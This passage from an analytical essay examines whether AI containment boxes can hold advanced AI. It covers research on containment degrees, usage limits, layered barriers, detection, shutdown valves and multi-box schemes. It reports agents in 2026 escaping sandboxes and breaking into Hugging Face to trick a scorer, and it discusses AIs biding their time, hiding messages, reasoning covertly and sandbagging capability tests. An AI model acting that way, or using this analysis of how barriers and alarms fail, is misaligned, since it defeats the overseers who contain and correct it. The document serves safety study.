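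The first three Claude incidents involved six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, but that rate is not the chance that a sandbox fails. The search covered runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access, whether or not it had any reason to use it, and Anthropic later found an incident in a group of runs that the search had missed. The six runs also weren't independent, since four of them attacked the same company in the same badly configured test. A useful failure rate would count only the occasions when a model tried to get out, and would be calculated separately for boxes of different quality. Anthropic's training figures for Mythos Preview come closest, but the success rate of about one in five applies to one model and one company's training environments, and is almost no evidence of how well a purpose-built box would work.

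The record could also be missing some escapes, because companies can report only the ones they discover. Several of these went unnoticed for months, and an AI that was careful to leave no trace wouldn't appear in the record. There's no good evidence that this has happened, but the record can't rule it out.

The incidents show that operators can be wrong about which channels are closed. Anthropic and Irregular thought their tests had no internet connection. OpenAI thought its software service could only install software, and had checked. The internet connection was a known channel that nobody had checked, while the software service contained flaws that nobody knew about. The service was also a means of communication that its designers had not planned, which is the kind of channel Lampson described.

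Axios reports that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Their doubt is harder to dismiss for OpenAI's sandbox than for Irregular's, where an ordinary check of the connection would have prevented the incident. Mathematical verification of sandboxes is meant to prevent failures like OpenAI's, but a proof about the software service would have helped only if someone had thought to include messages between agents in the specification.

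The incidents left many of the known escape channels untested. The agents used software flaws, credentials and network connections. Nobody has reported one using heat, sound or radio to get out of a sandbox, which the agents didn't need to do since they had easier routes. None of them persuaded a gatekeeper to release it, either. The cases therefore support the argument most strongly for software, where people already kept finding new flaws, and provide almost no evidence about physical channels.

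A box for a superintelligence could be far stricter than these research sandboxes, but a superintelligence would also be far more capable than GPT-6.2 Astra. It isn't obvious which difference is larger. But people have to design the box before they know what it will hold, and models changed quickly in 2026. In April, the best model AISI had tested failed seven times out of ten against a weakly defended network. Eight months later, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time against a strongly defended one. If a sandbox held Mythos Preview in the spring, its operators would still have to test it again for each later model.

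## How much safety can an imperfect box buy?

Safe makers rate safes by how many minutes they resist a burglar with good tools. No safe keeps a determined burglar out forever, but banks still buy them because the delay gives the police time to respond to an alarm. Several researchers have made a similar case for AI boxes they expect to fail eventually.

### Light, medium and heavy containment

*The AGI Containment Problem* begins with the objection that earlier proposed boxes were so burdensome that AI projects facing competition seemed unlikely to use them. Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy asked whether boxes that were easier to use could still reduce the risk, and sorted containment into three degrees by the burden it puts on developers.

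| Degree | Cost to developers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Small, like adopting a software library | Firewalls, ordinary sandboxes, an off-switch within reach |
| Medium | Noticeable, but of the same order of magnitude as working without it | Specialised hardware, clearing what the AI has learned about its researchers between runs |
| Heavy | Severe loss of speed or usefulness | A few yes-or-no answers, running the AI encrypted, a very remote data centre |

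The 2017 guidelines also require strong theoretical reasons to believe that nothing inside heavy containment could get around it. Babcock and colleagues doubted that light containment would be enough for a superintelligence. They also expected competition to rule out heavy containment, since anyone who used it would fall behind. So a superintelligence would probably need the kind of box they thought developers were least likely to build.

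"The AGI Containment Problem" (2016) proposes boxes mainly for testing, and its example doesn't require a malicious AI. A very capable AI learns to play Super Mario Brothers and cares only about its score. Human players have already found bugs that let them set the score to the largest number the game can store. The AI might find those too, then look for flaws in the computer running the game in case an even higher score is possible. OpenAI's agents did something similar in 2026 when they broke into Hugging Face to learn how to trick a scorer. Light containment could stop some behaviour of this kind, and it takes little effort.

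A medium box adds layers to a light one, and a heavy box adds more. An AI can usually attack an outer layer only after breaking the layers inside it, but some routes skip layers. According to the 2016 paper, an AI's outputs might give it control much higher up the system, which would leave the box with fewer effective layers than its plans show. A gatekeeper who opens the box from outside makes nearly all the layers irrelevant.

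Developers test an AI because they don't know how capable it is, but they need some idea of its capability to choose a strong enough box for the tests. The paper therefore asks for a box that would stay secure even if the AI were significantly more intelligent than its developers expected.

### A limited number of uses

*Catching Treacherous Turn* (Turchin, 2021) proposes limiting how often people use an advanced AI. Alexey Turchin calls each use, such as one answer to one question, an "AI-tick", and assumes each one has a small chance of causing a catastrophe. If that chance is 1 in 10,000 and people ask 1,000 questions, the chance of no catastrophe is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90%.

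A self-driving car makes so many decisions that it needs an extremely low error rate. Turchin thinks that people could solve some of their hardest problems with far fewer answers from an advanced AI. They could also save uses by asking it to write a narrower program, for instance one that searches for drugs, and then running that program many times. (They would still have to check the program, which comes from the AI they don't trust.)

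The same arithmetic is also an argument against permanent boxing. At Turchin's error rate, a catastrophe becomes more likely than not after about 6,900 questions, and almost certain after a million.

His model treats a catastrophe as a random fault, like a tyre bursting. That suits an AI that makes honest mistakes, but an AI that wants to escape can choose its moment. It might behave perfectly for 999 questions and use the one that gives it the best opening. The figure of 1 in 10,000 would then be of very little use, because the danger would depend on whether any of the 1,000 questions gave the AI an opening. A limit on questions still helps by reducing the number of openings.

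Turchin also proposes limiting the AI's capability. He compares a safe AI to a nuclear reactor, which runs at a steady level without becoming a bomb. He suggests a limit equivalent to about ten people working together, based on the number of people a boss typically manages in a small organisation, and describes this figure as an intuitive bet. He considers anything above 1,000 people unsafe. Operators would also need a reliable way to measure the AI's capability, and the AI might have reasons to underperform on the test.

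In one of the most detailed defences of boxing, he concludes that boxing can help stop an AI from becoming a superintelligence but can't be relied on to hold one that already exists. The second point is the main conclusion of the argument from escape channels.

### RAND's five security levels

Security engineers usually ask which attackers a system can stop and at what cost. RAND's 2024 report on protecting model weights defines five security levels by the class of attacker each one can stop.

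| Level | Attackers it is meant to stop | Independent layers |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | No set number |
| SL2 | Most professional opportunists | No set number |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | 2 |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber institutions | 4 |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the very best institutions | 8 |

None of the definitions guarantees that a system will stop its attackers. A system at one of the first four levels can "likely thwart" them. For SL5, RAND says only that somebody "could plausibly" claim that the system would stop most of them. In 2024, RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible and expected that achieving it would require help from the national security community.

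The experts RAND interviewed mostly agreed about the lower security levels and disagreed widely about the higher ones. Some thought the measures for SL3 would stop every class of attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest. They argued most about measures that would make staff less productive, which a strict box would often need.

These levels are for keeping thieves out, but the idea of making an attack harder and riskier also applies to a box. An escape attempt may use up time and computing power that a boxed AI needs for its assigned work, and may expose it to detection.

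### The arithmetic of layers

Using several barriers in sequence is standard practice in nuclear safety. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) quotes the US nuclear regulator's requirement for "multiple independent and redundant layers", so that safety doesn't depend on any single layer, however robust. Turchin points out that the reactor at Chernobyl had no concrete containment building, which would have been one of the last barriers.

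Layering safeguards can greatly reduce risk if they fail independently. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) compares one excellent safeguard, which fails 1% of the time, with mediocre ones that each fail 10% of the time. Ten mediocre safeguards would all fail only once in ten billion times, making them 100 million times safer than the excellent one.

Now take a box with five barriers, each with a 0.1 chance of failing. If they are independent, the chance that all five fail is 0.1⁵ = 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000. But suppose there is also a 0.02 chance of a shared flaw that opens all five at once. The total is then

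0.02 + 0.98 × 0.00001 ≈ 0.02001,

which is about 2,000 times higher.

| Barriers | Chance that all fail, if independent | With a 2% shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 11.8% |
| 2 | 1% | 3.0% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 2.0% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 2.0% |

Barriers beyond the third barely reduce the risk. A designer with five barriers would gain almost nothing by adding five more, but could halve the risk by cutting the chance of a shared flaw to 1%.

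Shared flaws are common in computing. Several software barriers may run on the same faulty processor, or one administrator's password may open them all. AI could make the problem worse if companies use it to write, defend and test the same software. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) says that defence in depth depends on independent layers, and warns that similar models will tend to share blind spots. One model may introduce a flaw, a second fail to guard against it and a third fail to test for it. The paper also cites evidence that more capable models make more correlated errors.

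Layers also protect only the channels they are on, so a box needs them on every channel. RAND warns that spending more on defense against one category of attack doesn't make up for a gap in another. Five independent barriers on each of 40 channels would give about a 99.96% chance that all 40 are closed, compared with the 67% calculated earlier for channels that are each 99% secure. If each channel had a separate 2% chance of a flaw that defeats all five of its barriers, the figure would drop to about 45%.

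### One attacker faces every barrier

Even barriers that share no parts, staff or suppliers face the same AI. If it is clever enough to get through the first, it is more likely to be clever enough to get through the second.

Suppose the designers don't know how capable their AI is. There is a 90% chance that it's fairly weak, with only a 1% chance of beating each barrier, and a 10% chance that it's very strong, with a 91% chance of beating each one. Averaged over both cases, each barrier still fails 10% of the time. But the chance that all five fail is now

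0.9 × 0.01⁵ + 0.1 × 0.91⁵ ≈ 0.062,

or about 6%, instead of 1 in 100,000. Nearly all of that comes from the possibility that the AI is strong. Testing each barrier separately wouldn't reveal the problem, because there is nothing wrong with the barriers.

The comparison with nuclear power is weakest here. Unlike a reactor that runs out of control, an AI might look for gaps in its containment, and it could put most of its effort into whichever barrier was holding it back.

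Turchin's estimate shows how misleading it can be to multiply probabilities. He lists about 30 ways to confine an AI and supposes that each fails 90% of the time. Multiplying these gives about a 4% chance (0.9³⁰) that all 30 fail, and so a 96% chance of success. He notes the objection that a powerful enough agent would get through every stage or find a way around them all, and links it to Yudkowsky's general distrust of multiplying many small probabilities. The estimate might be reasonable for an AI of roughly human ability. For a superintelligence, the chance that all the measures fail is probably much closer to the chance that the single best one fails.

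### When a failed attempt ends the run

So far we have assumed that the AI can try to escape as often as it likes. Intrusion detection could limit its attempts, as a good alarm limits a burglar's. Babcock and colleagues recommend shutting the AI down when it breaks a rule of its container, so that it can't build on its progress from one attempt to the next.

Suppose each attempt has a chance *s* of succeeding and a chance *d* of the operators catching it and ending the run. Otherwise nothing happens and the AI can try again. The AI escapes only if a success comes before a capture, so its chance of ever escaping is

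*s* / (*s* + *d*).

If *s* is 1% and *d* is 20%, the chance of escape is 0.01/0.21, or about 5%. Without detection, the AI would almost certainly escape eventually, but detection keeps the chance at about 5% however long the box is in use. This weakens the premise that unlimited time favours the AI. An AI that understands these odds may also decide not to try.

Adding barriers makes an escape less likely to succeed and gives the operators more chances to notice the attempt. If more barriers reduced *s* to 0.01%, the chance of escape would fall to about 1 in 2,000. An AI with a 50% chance of setting off an alarm at each of five barriers would get past all of them unnoticed only about 3% of the time, though an AI good at avoiding one alarm would probably be good at avoiding the others.

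But the total risk stays at 5% only if operators don't replace a captured AI with an equally capable one that has the same motive. If they do so after every capture, each new AI has the same 5% chance of escaping, and over 20 such runs the chance that at least one escapes is about 62%.

Operators also need to trust their alarms. Suppose an AI tries to escape in one run out of 10,000, and the alarm goes off by mistake in 1% of the others. The operators would investigate about 100 false alarms for every escape attempt. Babcock and colleagues worry that developers will ignore or disable alarms that seem to go off for no reason.

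Detection also has to be quick. In the incidents of 2026, operators took between a few days and several months to notice. *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) argues that companies tightened their boxes after that summer, but their ability to detect a loss of control has not kept up with what AI can do. Detection could get harder. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes a worry among AI safety researchers that agents will learn to reason covertly, which would make their written reasoning less useful as a warning.

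In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026), Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, suggests giving an AI the main goal of being shut down and the secondary goal of doing useful work. The AI sits inside two sandboxes, one within the other. The inner one is deliberately weak, so that an AI with dangerous abilities would easily get out and press a shutdown button just outside it. An AI without those abilities can't reach the button, so it does useful work instead.

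The idea is clever because the AI has no reason to avoid setting off this alarm. Conitzer gives an informal proof that the alarm would prevent dangerous AI, but only under strong assumptions. Every dangerous ability must have a weaker version that is enough to reach the button, and developers must test an AI at that weaker level before they build a stronger one. The AI must then press the button, and people must respond by no longer building stronger AI. He especially doubts the last assumption, because a company whose AI kept shutting itself down would be tempted to strengthen the inner sandbox and carry on.

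### Many boxes at once

A small risk per box becomes a large one when there are many boxes. If each has an independent 1% chance of failing in a given year, the chance of at least one escape that year is about 10% with ten boxes and 63% with a hundred. Turchin thinks a box might hold the first human-level AI, but that any containment system would eventually break with millions of AIs running for many years.

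Negozio (2025), in *Aligning Artificial Superintelligence via a Multi-Box Protocol*, deliberately accepts this risk. He proposes keeping several very different superintelligences in separate boxes, unable to talk to people or directly to each other. Each can submit a proof that it is aligned (roughly, that its goals are good for humanity), and the others judge the proof. An AI gets out if it has a good record as a judge and several others with good records accept its proof.

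Negozio compares this to a professor whose students say that a flat tyre made them miss an exam. The professor separates them and asks each one which tyre it was. Students who are telling the truth will give the same answer, while liars have had no chance to arrange theirs. Similarly, the superintelligences that keep agreeing with each other should be the honest ones. He proves that, under his assumptions, the chance of identifying the honest group approaches 100% as the number of judgements grows.

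One of those assumptions is that any pair with a dishonest member agrees only by chance, exactly half the time. But an AI that judged honestly a thousand times and lied only when it mattered would almost always agree with the honest group. Liars can also agree without talking, since many students would probably pick the same tyre. Evidence that models' errors become more correlated as the models become more capable also casts doubt on the assumption.

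The paper concedes that keeping many boxed superintelligences raises the overall risk of at least one escape. It also assumes that somebody has solved the problem of boxing one. The best defence of the plan is that the extra risk might be temporary. If the AIs produced a trustworthy superintelligence within a few months, the boxes would have to hold only that long. But if none of them could prove that it was aligned, Negozio says the process would run forever, and the plan would require keeping many superintelligences boxed permanently instead of one.

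His treatment of deterrence is more convincing. The system destroys any AI that the others catch hiding messages, but it doesn't destroy the remaining AIs once the first has earned its release. If it did, each AI would know that it would probably be destroyed anyway, and would have little to lose by trying to escape.

### Carelessness and competition

A box might make people less careful. Turchin compares this to riders who go faster because they are wearing a helmet, and expects a company with an elaborate box to attempt more dangerous experiments. A box that halves the risk of each experiment increases the total risk if it leads the company to run more than twice as many. This is a good reason to decide in advance which experiments the box will be used for, but it doesn't justify running the same experiments without one. Failures can also correct overconfidence. Operators learned from the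 break-ins of 2026, which did no known catastrophic harm, that their sandboxes were weaker than they had thought.

Competition is a harder problem, because a company can know that its box is too weak and still have a reason not to strengthen it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that containment can fail without a technical escape, because operators grant an AI broad access to make it more useful. In *'We can't trust them completely'*, Gioino (2026) quotes researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning as saying that companies have often not deployed safeguards on models they run internally.

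Companies' published plans also vary widely. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored their plans for containment (security measures) from 0% to 74%. xAI and the South Korean company Naver both scored 0%. Amazon had the highest score, 50%, for evidence that its measures would be good enough. These scores rate only the written plans, so a company's actual security could be better or worse.

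Babcock and colleagues responded to competition by trying to make boxes convenient. They wanted containers that worked with the tools researchers already used, because a researcher may break an inconvenient restriction to get on with the job. This is sensible for light and medium containment, but a heavy box would still put a company at a disadvantage, largely because it keeps useful information in. Only a rule that applied to all competitors would stop a company from falling behind by using one.

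### Unboxed rivals and patient AIs

Even an excellent box around one company's AI doesn't protect the world from a competitor's unboxed AI, which can do whatever the first would have done. Turchin thinks that effective boxing could even give an advantage to projects that care less about safety, because a boxed AI can't prevent others from getting ahead. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) reports Bostrom's related point that if developers severely limit one system's intelligence, another system may set off explosive growth in AI ability instead.

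The careful company still has reason to keep its box. If each of two AIs has an independent 10% chance of causing a disaster, making one of them safe cuts the total risk from 19% to 10%. The boxed AI might also help people defend themselves, for example by finding software flaws so that users can fix them. But the more developers there are, the less any one of them can achieve alone. Turchin mentions a suggestion by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus that the world develop advanced AI as a single international project lasting decades, like the physics laboratory CERN. An elaborate box would make more sense there, since the project would have time to build one and no rival to overtake it.

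An AI might also defeat a partial box by behaving well until its operators become careless. This risk depends on how long the boxing lasts. If the operators plan to ask 1,000 questions and then erase the AI, it can't wait for long, and in the meantime it has to give useful answers to avoid suspicion. Waiting is also risky for the AI, because the operators may change its goals or replace it with a newer model. Turchin adds that an AI can't hide its thoughts before it has decided to hide them, so the decision might be visible for a moment. He admits that the moment could be as short as a millisecond, and that the workings of most neural networks are hard to read. In a permanent box, the AI can wait for decades, provided the operators keep using the same AI.

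### Hardening the outside world

Some researchers would put more of the effort into protecting the things an escaped AI might attack. Vermeer and Heitzenrater's *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable* summarises their RAND report on defending against a superintelligence. They grant that perfect containment may never exist, but they hypothesise that even a superintelligence must obey the limits of physics, computation and information theory, and that people can build useful defences on those limits.

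In their example, Alice and Bob want to exchange a secret message while an AI called AIvan tries to read it. Each time they assume AIvan is more capable, they add a defence. They move their keys offline, shield their equipment and adopt encryption meant to resist quantum computers. Finally, they use a one-time pad, a random key that is as long as the message and used only once. Without the key, AIvan can't recover the message, however intelligent it is, because every message of that length is equally consistent with the encrypted text.

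AIvan could still try to persuade Alice to hand over the key. Vermeer and Heitzenrater answer that persuasion is never certain to work, that a failed attempt may give AIvan away, and that the system can require several people to act together. They claim only that such defences would make an attack slower, harder and more likely to be noticed.

Unlike boxing, hardening protects against any AI, including one that a careless company never boxed or a criminal stole. But it is a much larger job than boxing one AI, because it would have to cover power stations, hospitals, banks, laboratories and the people who work in them, in every country. An escaped AI could look for the weakest of them, so the argument from escape channels applies to hardening too, with many more openings. Keeping a power grid running is also much harder than keeping one message secret, because the grid has to respond to the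 outside world all the time.

*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries* takes a position between boxing and hardening by proposing limits on what a powerful AI controls and knows. The paper acknowledges Bostrom's objection that a superintelligence might infer a great deal from very little evidence, which could make restrictions on its knowledge unreliable. It also notes that if an AI improves itself quickly, containment must already be in place, because no operator could keep up afterwards. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025) similarly advises developers to prepare containment measures that they can use quickly and adapt to the situation. A rapid response to AIs like those that escaped in 2026 could keep a nuisance from becoming a disaster, but it is much less clear that it would help against a superintelligence.

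### Not building it

Others conclude that if nobody can reliably contain a superintelligence or give it safe goals, people shouldn't build one yet. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that governments halt dangerous advances in AI until development can continue without catastrophic risk. People would keep access to current, safe AI applications. The researchers work at MIRI, which also published the survey of ways to stop data centres from leaking information.

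Someone could support strict sandboxes for today's models and still think that no sandbox would justify creating a superintelligence. Turchin, who designed one of the most elaborate boxes in the literature, says it would be better not to create such dangerous systems. He assumes that somebody will anyway, perhaps to get ahead of a rival.

The main objection to a pause is that the agreement has to hold too. A government might refuse to sign or might cheat, and a single secret project could produce the AI that everyone else had agreed not to build. The pause would also delay medical and scientific benefits, which would harm people who need them now. But inspectors would be dealing with people and large data centres, which are much easier to predict than a superintelligence. They could also start before anyone had built one, so an early mistake would be less likely to be irreversible.
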